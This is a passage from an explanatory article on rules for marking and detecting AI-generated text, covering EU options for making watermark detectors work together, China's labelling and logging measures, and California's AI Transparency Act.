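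The providers would keep their keys and databases private. A company that logs its model's text could take part as easily as one that watermarks it, which would remove much of the reason for logging's low rating on use across providers.

At a workshop on the study, some participants thought a central verifier would require companies to standardise too much. Puccetti therefore added a decentralised version, in which an authority would approve several independent organisations to run verifiers, each with its own standards. Providers would have more freedom, but a person might have to try several verifiers, because each could cover only some companies.

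Either version would add up the providers' false positives, as a shared log would.

The code does not require a verifier, but signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can choose from these options:

- a standard way for outside services to send queries to the right detectors and read the results, which would suit Puccetti's decentralised version;
- a "signpost", a mark that anyone can read and that identifies the detector to use;
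- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others;
- another solution that works equally well.

A signpost would avoid most of the extra false positives, because a human-written essay would rarely appear to contain one, so usually no provider's test would run. But a signpost is harder to add to text than to a picture. It would have to share a limited set of word choices with the secret watermark, and the code forbids a solution that weakens the watermark. Anyone who can read a signpost can also work out how to remove or copy it. For text, sending the query to every detector looks more practical, provided that the companies agree on much stricter thresholds.

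### December 2026, China and California

For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, an amendment to the Act gave providers until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. This may be why OpenAI could wait until October to begin marking ChatGPT's text, and why Anthropic's list of watermarked models had grown to include much older ones by early December. The roughly 190 signatories that Nemecek and colleagues counted still had no common place to check a text.

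The EU's AI Office enforces Article 50(2) for systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose providers also built the underlying models. Anyone with grounds to think a provider has broken the rule can complain to the regulators. A student could complain about an unreliable detector, but the regulators could not overturn her university's decision.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, normally require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Under Article 9, a provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. These logs help the authorities trace a person, which is close to the opposite of the EU's approach. A provider could keep them without building a database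 for matching text.

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool. Legislators postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The tool must recognise images, video and audio generated by the company's own systems, but the law does not cover text.
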